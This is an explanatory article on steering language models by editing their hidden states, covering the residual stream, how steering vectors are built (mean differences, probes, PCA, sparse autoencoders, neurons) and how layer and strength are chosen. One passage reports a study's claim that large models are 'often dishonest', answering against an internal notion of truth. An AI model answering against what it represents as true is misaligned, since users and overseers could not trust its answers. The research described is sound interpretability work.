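# Controlling language models through their hidden representations

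## What does it mean to control a model through its hidden states?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called hidden states. Steering means changing these numbers while the model runs, for example to make it answer in lowercase or stop producing insults, without changing the prompt or the trained network. Some authors call this activation engineering or representation engineering. The technique assumes that a property of the text, or of the answer to come, corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states.

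### One prompt, from text to next word

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran et al., 2024) uses the example request "List some facts about Lionel Messi". The model first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), and its token vectors have 768 entries each. In large models, each vector can have tens of thousands of entries.

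The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "Messi" can pick up something from "Lionel" and from "List". The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it to what is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for layer l as follows, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

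x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running sum x is the residual stream, and it is the hidden state that researchers most often read or change. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that layers read from and add to, where information stays unless a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this, because a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 reaches every later layer, as if one of the model's own blocks had added it.

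After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token:

logit(w) = x_final · U_w

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats. The residual stream is a sum, so each logit is a sum too, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits each logit into one part per block plus a part from the original embedding. A vector v added just before the unembedding therefore changes the logit of token w by exactly v · U_w. If the same vector is added earlier, it also changes what all the later blocks compute, and no such short formula gives the result.

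Researchers can also use the unembedding matrix to quickly inspect a vector they plan to add. Stolfo and colleagues, who worked with the small open models Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, multiplied their vectors by this matrix and looked at which tokens scored highest. For the "answer in JSON" vector, these included "json" and opening brackets, which are common in that data format. For the lowercase vector, they included "lower" and "lowest", but also the fragment "russ", which has no obvious connection to lowercase.

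### Why a property might be a direction

The idea is older than current models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and others found that in their networks' word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen", as though adding one fixed vector changed the gender a word referred to. This arithmetic did not always work. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026).

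*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea the form that most later work uses. Each property i has its own direction W_i, and a hidden state is a weighted sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …, where x_i is the degree to which property i is present. The paper gives three reasons to expect this. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template gives a graded output, which is an amount along a direction. Second, a later layer can pick out a property stored this way with a single weighted sum. Third, directions should let a model generalise from fewer examples. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, in a simplified model of language, next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour representing properties as directions. Experiments on LLaMA-2 confirmed some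 of its predictions.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small artificial networks use almost perpendicular directions to store more properties than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. It causes interference, because the direction for each property overlaps slightly with those for several others. If large models do the same, pushing the state along the "lowercase" direction also moves it a little along directions for unrelated properties.

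All this remains a hypothesis, and its strong version, that *every* property is a single direction, is false. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months as well. Moving a hidden state in one fixed direction therefore cannot take it through the week and back to Monday. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use them to do sums such as "two days from Monday".

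The weak version, that *some* properties are directions, has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues point out that it can't be refuted, because anyone can answer a counterexample by saying that this property wasn't one of those meant. They suggest that researchers make the claim for one model, one layer, one property and one dataset at a time. An experiment by Nanda and others shows why these details matter. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of hidden-state values, on a model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model had a direction for ownership, but a researcher who tested only for colour would have concluded that it had no direction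 for the pieces.

The theory's mathematical results concern the last layer, just before the unembedding, but the clearest directions and the strongest steering effects appear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The usual practice of steering at a middle layer is therefore supported only by experiments.

### The first steering experiments

Researchers working on image generators were already moving internal vectors along a "smile" direction in 2016. For text, the term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and used gradient descent to find a vector that would make the model produce a chosen sentence when added to its hidden states. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the target, they reached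 99 or more when they added the vector in the middle of the network, at layers 6 and 7 of 12, compared with 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the output. They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant and shop reviews and subtracted the average for 100 negative ones. Adding the difference to the vector of a new sentence often flipped its sentiment.

One search per sentence is slow, though, and a vector that encodes a whole sentence is closer to compression than to control. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the search. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference while the model worked on an unrelated prompt. In general form:

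h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v the steering vector, and α the steering strength. With the love-minus-hate vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), a wedding vector at the sixth layer, which worked best, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

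Later the same year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended this work in *Representation Engineering* to properties that matter for safety, including honesty, harmfulness and power-seeking. They also treated reading a property from the hidden states and controlling it as separate tasks, which the earlier work had not done. The field has grown fast since. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

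### Reading is one thing, writing another

To read a property, a researcher collects hidden states from texts that have it and texts that lack it, and trains a linear probe on them. The probe computes w · h + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. To write a property, the researcher changes the hidden state using the formula above, h′ = h + αv. Using the probe's weights w as v does not necessarily produce the expected behaviour, even though reading and writing look like the same operation in opposite directions.

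A successful probe shows only that the hidden state contains information in a form that a weighted sum can recover, not that later layers use it. Zou and colleagues found an example with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When LLaMA-2-Chat 70B had to choose the answer it rated most probable, it was right 29.9% of the time. A direction drawn from the same model's hidden states picked the right answer 66 to 70% of the time, depending on the examples used to find it. Zou and colleagues conclude that the larger models are often dishonest, meaning that they give answers at odds with an internal notion of truth. The more cautious reading is that the hidden states contained information about correctness that had little effect on the choice.

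To show that a model *uses* a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. Zou and colleagues distinguish several interventions: strengthening or weakening activity along the direction, removing that activity to see whether the behaviour fails, and then restoring it to see whether the behaviour returns. They warn that what works for reading a model's hidden states may not work for controlling the model.

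### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

People usually change a model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt or by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour they want.

| | What changes | Access it takes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | A text box | Extra tokens in every request |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, or a provider's training service | Training data and computation beforehand |
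| Steering | The hidden states, during the run | The weights, and software that can interrupt the run | Example prompts beforehand, then one small addition per token |

According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning, and people can combine it with prompting. It is also easy to undo, since removing the vector restores the original model exactly. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of modest size because steering requires access to a model's hidden states. People who use a commercial chatbot through a website don't have that access.

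A prompt changes the hidden states too, but only to states that some text can produce. Turner and colleagues argue that a model trained on the work of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have no prompt that brings out eloquent mathematics, because the training data contained none. They suggest that steering might activate both abilities together. However, states that no text can produce never occurred in training, so there is no guarantee that the later layers will handle them sensibly.

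### What "fine-grained" means

"Fine-grained control" may refer to control over narrow features of a model's output. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests five such constraints: write everything in lowercase, answer in exactly one sentence, use no commas, end on a question, and close with "Hope this helps!". Constraints like these are a harder test of the linear hypothesis than sentiment is. For example, "Do not mention the word X" is a different instruction for every X.

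Control can also mean adjusting the strength of the intervention, because the user can turn α up or down. The output may not change smoothly with α. When Subramani and colleagues steered "the desserts were very bland" towards positive sentiment, nothing changed at strengths 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the sentence described the desserts as "very tasty". In the other direction, a strength of 1.5 turned a sentence about excellent food into "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter".

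It can also describe how little of the network the intervention changes, such as one layer, a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block), or a single direction from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A small intervention can still have a large effect, because the residual stream carries the change into every later layer.

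### How researchers judge success

The obvious way to test control is to check whether the target behaviour appears. A short program can do this for some targets. IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction, comes with a script that checks, for example, whether an answer contains a comma or is valid JSON. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they need a baseline. Stolfo and colleagues found that about 10% of answers passed the format checks when the models received neither instructions nor steering, because some answers happen to contain no commas.

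An answer can also pass the check and be useless. An empty reply, for example, has no commas. So researchers also measure whether the model still does the original task, often using another model as a judge. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request would contain, and answer them for each response. The quality score is the share of yes answers. The judge never saw the formatting instruction, so the score measures only how well the response meets the request, though GPT-4o's blind spots can distort it.

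Perplexity is a third instrument. It measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it))

T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Turner and colleagues use perplexity in two ways. First, they measured the steered GPT-2-XL's perplexity on existing text. The wedding vector lowered it on sentences about weddings and left it about the same elsewhere, as a clean change of topic should. Second, they measured a different model's perplexity on the steered model's output, to estimate fluency. On prompts that tend to provoke offensive replies, steering OPT (6.7 billion parameters) cut the toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8, indicating less fluent text. Low perplexity doesn't prove quality,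 because repetitive text is very easy to predict.

Another question is whether the effect holds on inputs unlike those that produced the vector. Cai and colleagues extract their instruction vectors from 1,014 questions and test them on 1,014 others. For reasoning, they also test on problems of a different type, where gains on the familiar problems often failed to carry over. They also evaluate the model beyond its first reply. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored 42% at deciding whether to call a software tool, ask for missing details or decline, compared with 40.5% for prompting. On what came after that decision, the steering method scored 16.25%, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

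## How is the direction for a behaviour found?

Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on example texts, recording its hidden states and reducing them to one vector. They must choose the texts, the layer and token at which to read the hidden states, and the formula that produces the vector. Different formulas can give quite different directions from the same hidden states.

### The difference in means

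The most common construction takes a set of texts that have the property and a set that lack it, averages the hidden states of each set, and subtracts:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of texts in the two sets. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) attributes the method's popularity to how well it works. Ideally the texts come as contrastive pairs of inputs that differ only in the property, such as the same question with and without "Answer in lowercase". Whatever the two texts share, such as the topic of the question, then cancels out.

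The love-minus-hate vector of Turner and colleagues applies this formula to a single pair, so it also includes every accidental difference between the two texts. Averaging over many pairs reduces the accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but not those that recur in all of them.

### The weights of a linear probe

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, turns the weighted sum into a probability that the property is present:

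p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples, and some researchers then use w as the steering vector. If the states with and without the property form two normally distributed clouds of the same shape, the best weights have an exact formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The probe's weights are therefore the difference in means, corrected for how the coordinates vary together.

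An example with only two coordinates shows the effect. Suppose the mean with the property is (4, 2), the mean without it is (2, 2), and the shared covariance is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Then:

μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 0)

Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

w = (1·2 − 1·0, −1·2 + 2·0) = (2, −2)

The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, yet the classifier gives it as much weight as the first. The covariance above would arise if the same random disturbance n affected both coordinates and the first also contained independent noise e, each with variance 1. The first coordinate would then be 4 + n + e with the property and 2 + n + e without it, while the second would always be 2 + n. Subtracting the second from the first removes n and leaves 2 + e with the property and e without it, which makes the groups easier to tell apart.

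The state (4, 4) has a first coordinate equal to the average for states with the property, so the difference in means classifies it as having the property. But its second coordinate is 2 above average, so the disturbance must be 2. Without the disturbance, the first coordinate would have been 2, the average for states without the property. If the two groups are equally common, this state is about seven times as likely to lack the property as to have it.

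Steering with the two vectors also gives different results. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), moves the average state without the property from (2, 2) to (4, 2), which is the average state with it. Adding the probe's weights, (2, −2), moves it to (4, 0), which the classifier scores as a very clear case of the property, although states with the property rarely lie there. The probe's weights are the best direction for telling the groups apart, but they are not the displacement from one group's average to the other's.

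Neither the probe's weights nor the difference in means works better on every real model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) tested both on making output less toxic. On Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 62.5% without steering, 63.5% with the probe's weights and 70.8% with the difference in means. On Llama-2-7B, it was 62.8% without steering, 71.4% with the probe's weights and 67.9% with the difference in means.

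### Principal components and subspaces

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector u along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. This u maximises uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors. A researcher can apply PCA to all the recorded states without labels. In the two-dimensional example, with equally many states from each group, C is [[3, 1], [1, 1]], because the distance between the two means adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate. The first principal component is about (0.92, 0.38). It leans towards the second coordinate because the disturbance n moves both coordinates in the same direction, and PCA does not separate that variation from the variation due to the property.

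The table compares the three directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen state with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen state without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Construction | Unit direction in the example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0.84 |
| Probe weights | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.92 |
| First principal component of all states | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.79 |

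Researchers can focus PCA on the property by applying it to the paired differences h(x₊) − h(x₋), in which the shared content has cancelled. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, first subtract the average difference, which leaves only the variation between pairs. PCA then recovers the property's direction if the property shifts all pairs along the same line but some much further than others. If the shift is identical for every pair, subtracting the average removes it, and PCA can't find the direction.

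PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, because the data vary equally along u and −u. Researchers sometimes choose the sign that points towards the positive examples. Torop and colleagues cite earlier evidence that PCA steers less well than the difference in means, but Ye and colleagues found the opposite. With ordinary negative examples, PCA of the differences succeeded more often than their average on Gemma 2 9B (77% against 60%), Qwen2.5 7B (65% against 58%) and Llama 3.1 8B (48% against 35%).

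Some properties need more than one direction, like the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found. A researcher can then keep the first k principal components, or take the mean differences for several related behaviours and make them perpendicular to one another. With these unit vectors as the columns of a matrix U, the part of a hidden state that lies in the subspace is:

h_sub = U Uᵀ h = (u₁ · h)u₁ + … + (u_k · h)u_k

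The numbers u₁ · h to u_k · h are the state's coordinates within the subspace, and the researcher can change them together. In the Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire gives the example of a rabbit feature in image models that takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. A July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that such multidimensional features pose little problem for the linear picture, as long as features still add and scale like vectors.

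Newer evidence puts that condition in doubt. Hewitt (*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer well towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. A vector that produces a behaviour at one strength is therefore not necessarily the model's direction for that behaviour.

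### What the examples put into the vector

None of these formulas can separate the target from other properties that vary along with it. Suppose the texts with the property in the two-dimensional example are also longer, which raises their mean in the second coordinate from 2 to 3. The difference in means becomes (2, 1), so steering with it also pushes towards long texts. The probe's weights become (1, 0) and no longer use the second coordinate.

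The kind of text used to build a direction also affects how well it works. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to make it better at mathematics. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that this edit amounts to steering. Qwen tended to get stuck in loops, and Astra built its direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition. This direction worked substantially better than one built from Qwen's own answers.

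Ye and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of sources. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four families of tasks: mentioning a concept such as coffee (11 targets), adopting a style or mood (7 targets), refusing requests, and giving readable but false answers. They added the vector in the same way each time and varied only the text and tokens used to derive it. A trial counted as a success if a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, found that the text showed the behaviour and was still normal and readable. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

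| Text the vector comes from | State at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Request and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Averaging over answers that display the behaviour, a common method, gave the weakest vectors. The strongest came from the last token of the request, after the model has processed the instruction but before it responds. These results are the best from a search over layers and strengths, so a user who has to fix the settings in advance should expect weaker ones. But the last token still beat the answer average when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

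They then wrote prompts that stop just before the behaviour would appear. For the concept "dog", the prompt contains an instruction and three example answers about dogs, followed by a new question and an answer that breaks off at "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors from the last token of these prompts steered best on all three models.

In another test, on 16 tasks such as giving the antonym of a word, vectors taken from the hidden state just before the answer also steered the model far better than vectors taken from text that contained the answer. Once the model has written "small" in reply to "big", it has already done the task the vector is meant to trigger.

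Vectors from answers do sometimes work, particularly for style. Ye and colleagues explain that in the middle of an answer full of emoji, the model is also about to write the next emoji. To test this, they took the direction u found just before the behaviour and removed it from the answer-based vector v:

v_without = v − ((v · u) / (u · u)) u

For vectors computed from a request and its answer, the success rate fell from 52% to 31% on Gemma, from 53% to 33% on Qwen, and from 23% to 15% on Llama.

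The state just before the behaviour also holds a lot that has nothing to do with it, such as the chat format, the final question and the half-finished sentence. Tail subtraction removes this material. For each prompt, the researcher runs the model again on its last part alone, with the same question and the same half-finished answer but without the instruction and the examples, and subtracts:

s_i = h_last(full prompt i) − h_last(tail i)

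The steering vector is the average of the s_i or their first principal component. The full prompt and its tail are a strict contrastive pair because they have the same ending and differ only in what comes before it. On Gemma, averaging the positive examples alone gave a success rate of 29%, subtracting ordinary negative examples raised it to 60%, and subtracting tails raised it to 86%. On Llama, the hardest of the three models to steer, the success rates were 17%, 35% and 55%.

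The study covers only simple vector addition, on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An earlier study of a few personality traits reached a different conclusion about which source text works best.

The same pairs give a different vector at each layer, because every layer adds to the residual stream. No formula identifies the best layer to take the vector from. Ye and colleagues searched for it, and searched separately for the layer at which to add the vector.

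### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods start from a behaviour that someone has named and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from ordinary text, without labels, and the researcher then looks for an entry that matches the behaviour. If each entry stands for one concept, the researcher can steer that concept without changing others that happened to vary with it in a set of examples.

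The SAE has an encoder, which turns a hidden state h into a list z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from z:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

The list z is much longer than h, but nearly all its entries are zero. In many recent SAEs σ is the JumpReLU function, which keeps a value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

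The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each row of W_dec is a direction in the space of hidden states, and researchers call it a feature.

Researchers steer with these rows rather than with the encoder's weights, for a reason that the two-dimensional example illustrates. The encoder detects features, and like the probe's (2, −2) its weights can include coordinates that only help to cancel noise. The decoder's rows are what the SAE adds together to rebuild the state. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer by setting entry f of z to a chosen value α and restoring the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The whole operation then reduces to adding a multiple of d_f, the decoder row for entry f:

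h′ = h + (α − z_f) d_f

One behaviour may correspond to many features, and researchers usually combine them. They run the SAE on positive and negative examples, select features that separate the two, and add those typical of the positive examples and subtract those typical of the negative ones, each multiplied by its average activation z̄:

v = Σ z̄₊,j d_j − Σ z̄₋,j d_j

Researchers use the labelled examples again to choose features, which is difficult. The usual method scores each feature by how strongly it separates the examples and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues tested this method on Gemma-2-2B by keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did.

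A feature that steers well may still score low because of feature splitting, in which an SAE breaks one concept into several similar features. Adding the close neighbours of top-scoring features raised success at reducing toxicity on Llama-2-7B from 80.8% to 85.3%, but with the same scoring method it made no difference on Gemma-2-2B (73.8% both times).

Features also come without labels, so Jørgensen and Hansen labelled those of Gemma 2 9B by checking which ones were active in Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with a topic such as "baseball". With these labels, steering with SAEs worked much better than an earlier benchmark had suggested, though still not as well as prompting.

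Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power. He, Wang and colleagues used 14 Nvidia H20 processors in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) to train SAEs for versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the two smaller models, they trained a separate SAE for each of three locations in every layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they covered only the residual stream of layers 0 to 8.

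The reconstruction also loses information. When He and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of its own hidden states, it generally predicted text better if the SAE could use 160 features per token rather than 80. But more active features make each state harder to interpret.

A larger dictionary does not always help. For the outputs of the attention blocks, the dictionary with 65,000 entries was less stable than the one with 16,000. He and colleagues suspect feature splitting, and also feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Any dictionary may also lack an entry for the behaviour a researcher wants.

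### Using single neurons

The model's own feed-forward blocks already contain a fixed set of directions. Such a block consists of neurons, and neuron i adds its activation a_i(h), a number that depends on the current hidden state, times a fixed output vector w_i:

feedforward(h) = Σ a_i(h) w_i

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo it.

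In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. He argued that the image neuron detects V-shaped outlines, which cat faces and car fronts share, and that many other apparent mixtures arise as a neuron generalises step by step. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

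These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata points out. In 2023 his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A recount on GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

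IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. *NeuronScope* (2026) supports the older view with a method that splits one neuron's activity into separate clusters of meaning, such as contextual causation and the use of prepositions.

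Neurons do better on other measurements. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes no more active neurons than SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

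For steering, what a neuron adds to the residual stream matters more than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to two unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Adding neurons' output vectors to the hidden states of open models steered them about as well as trained methods did, without any training or labelled examples. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

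## How is a direction applied during generation?

To apply a steering vector v with the formula h′ = h + αv, a researcher still has to choose the layer and tokens at which to add it, the size of α, and how long to keep steering during generation. A good vector may do nothing at the wrong layer, and too large an α ruins the text.

### The layer

Researchers search for the best layer at which to add the vector, just as they do for the layer to extract it from. Stolfo and colleagues tested a subset of layers on held-out requests and used perplexity to check that steering had not degraded the text. If no layer improved the results for an instruction, they did not steer for it.

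*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a more systematic search. It uses questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the two answers, the model's preference for the behaviour is:

π = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

The researcher adds the vector at each layer in turn, with α = 1 and α = −1, and finds the layer where the average π differs most between the two. They then test that layer and the four on each side of it with α from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5. For each layer, they add the largest increase in π from a positive α to the largest decrease from a negative α, and choose the layer with the highest total. In a model with 32 layers, this takes over a hundred passes through the questions. The search measures only the model's preference between two ready-made answers, not the quality of text it writes freely.

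A vector may work best when added at a different layer from the one it came from. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took directions from a sparse autoencoder for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, but steering worked better at layer 33. The paper suggests that adding a vector at an earlier layer leaves the model more layers to process and correct the change. The researchers chose layer 33 after seeing the results, which they acknowledge could introduce bias.

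*Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer to steer varies from input to input, and trains a predictor to choose the layer from the input's hidden state. A predictor is needed because methods that find the best layers for a single input do so by comparing the results with the correct answer, which a user doesn't have (*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, 2026).

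### The tokens, and how long to steer

The software can add the vector to any token of the prompt or the answer. Stolfo and colleagues add it to all of them, because models tend to follow instructions less closely as their answers grow longer.

The usable range of the steering strength α depends on which tokens the vector is applied to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared four options. Its experiments used strengths up to 50 on a Gemma model and 80 on a LLaMA model when the vector was applied only to the last prompt token or only to the answer tokens. The maximum was 5 on both models when the vector was applied to every prompt token, and 3 when it was applied to every prompt and answer token. A value of α from one study therefore means little in another that steers different tokens.

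Steering every token of the answer makes the text less fluent as the steered behaviour grows stronger, according to *Right Token, Right Time* (2026). Some methods therefore steer only a random share of the tokens, and others steer only where a sparse autoencoder detects certain content, such as toxic text.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, went further by applying existing vectors only for a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the models' general abilities, sometimes when only one token was steered. It also worked for instructions about the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning.

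A brief push can last because later tokens take in information from earlier ones through attention. The output of an attention head is a weighted average over the earlier tokens:

output = Σ weight_j · content_j / Σ weight_j

The head computes the weight and content of token j from that token's hidden state. Changing one hidden state therefore changes how much later tokens attend to it and what they receive from it. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, the right change to one existing token's hidden state gives exactly the same output as adding a word to the prompt. The proof covers one layer with all other hidden states held fixed, not a whole model. The second reason is that the words the model writes under steering become part of the text it continues.

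*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that an instruction in the prompt changes the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

### Setting the strength

The simplest rule is to try several values of α and keep the best. The best value depends on the length of v. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the difference in means was (2, 0), so α = 1 with that vector gives the same push as α = 2 with the unit vector u = (1, 0). Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, scale their vectors to length 1 so that α alone sets the size of the push. With their vector for the difficulty of an explanation, a positive α on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave explanations with a difficulty score of 8.4 out of 10, and a negative α gave 2.8. Fluency was above 8 in both cases. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushing towards simple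 text lowered fluency to 6.6 and scientific accuracy to 4.1.

A fixed α has less effect on a long hidden state than on a short one, and lengths differ. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured them at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through each model. The lengths typically varied by 6 to 9% around their average in the Llama and Qwen models, but by 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. One remedy is to make the push a fixed multiple κ of the state's own length:

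h′ = h + κ‖h‖u

The state h = (1.5, 2) has length 2.5, so κ = 0.4 gives a push of 1 and the new state (2.5, 2). A state twice as long would get a push of 2.

The remaining rule, which Stolfo and colleagues use for format instructions, takes account of how much of the property the state already has. They compute z̄, the average projection on u of the states where the instruction is present, and move each new state to that value:

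c = z̄ − h · u

h′ = h + cu

In the example, the average state with the property is (4, 2), so z̄ = 4. For h = (1.5, 2), the projection h · u is 1.5, which makes c = 2.5 and the new state (4, 2). For (3.8, 2), whose projection is already close to z̄, c is only 0.2. For (5, 2), c is −1, so the rule also reduces the property in a state that has too much of it. The rule suits instructions that a text either follows or breaks. For the length of an answer, which has no single right value, Stolfo and colleagues tried several values of c instead.

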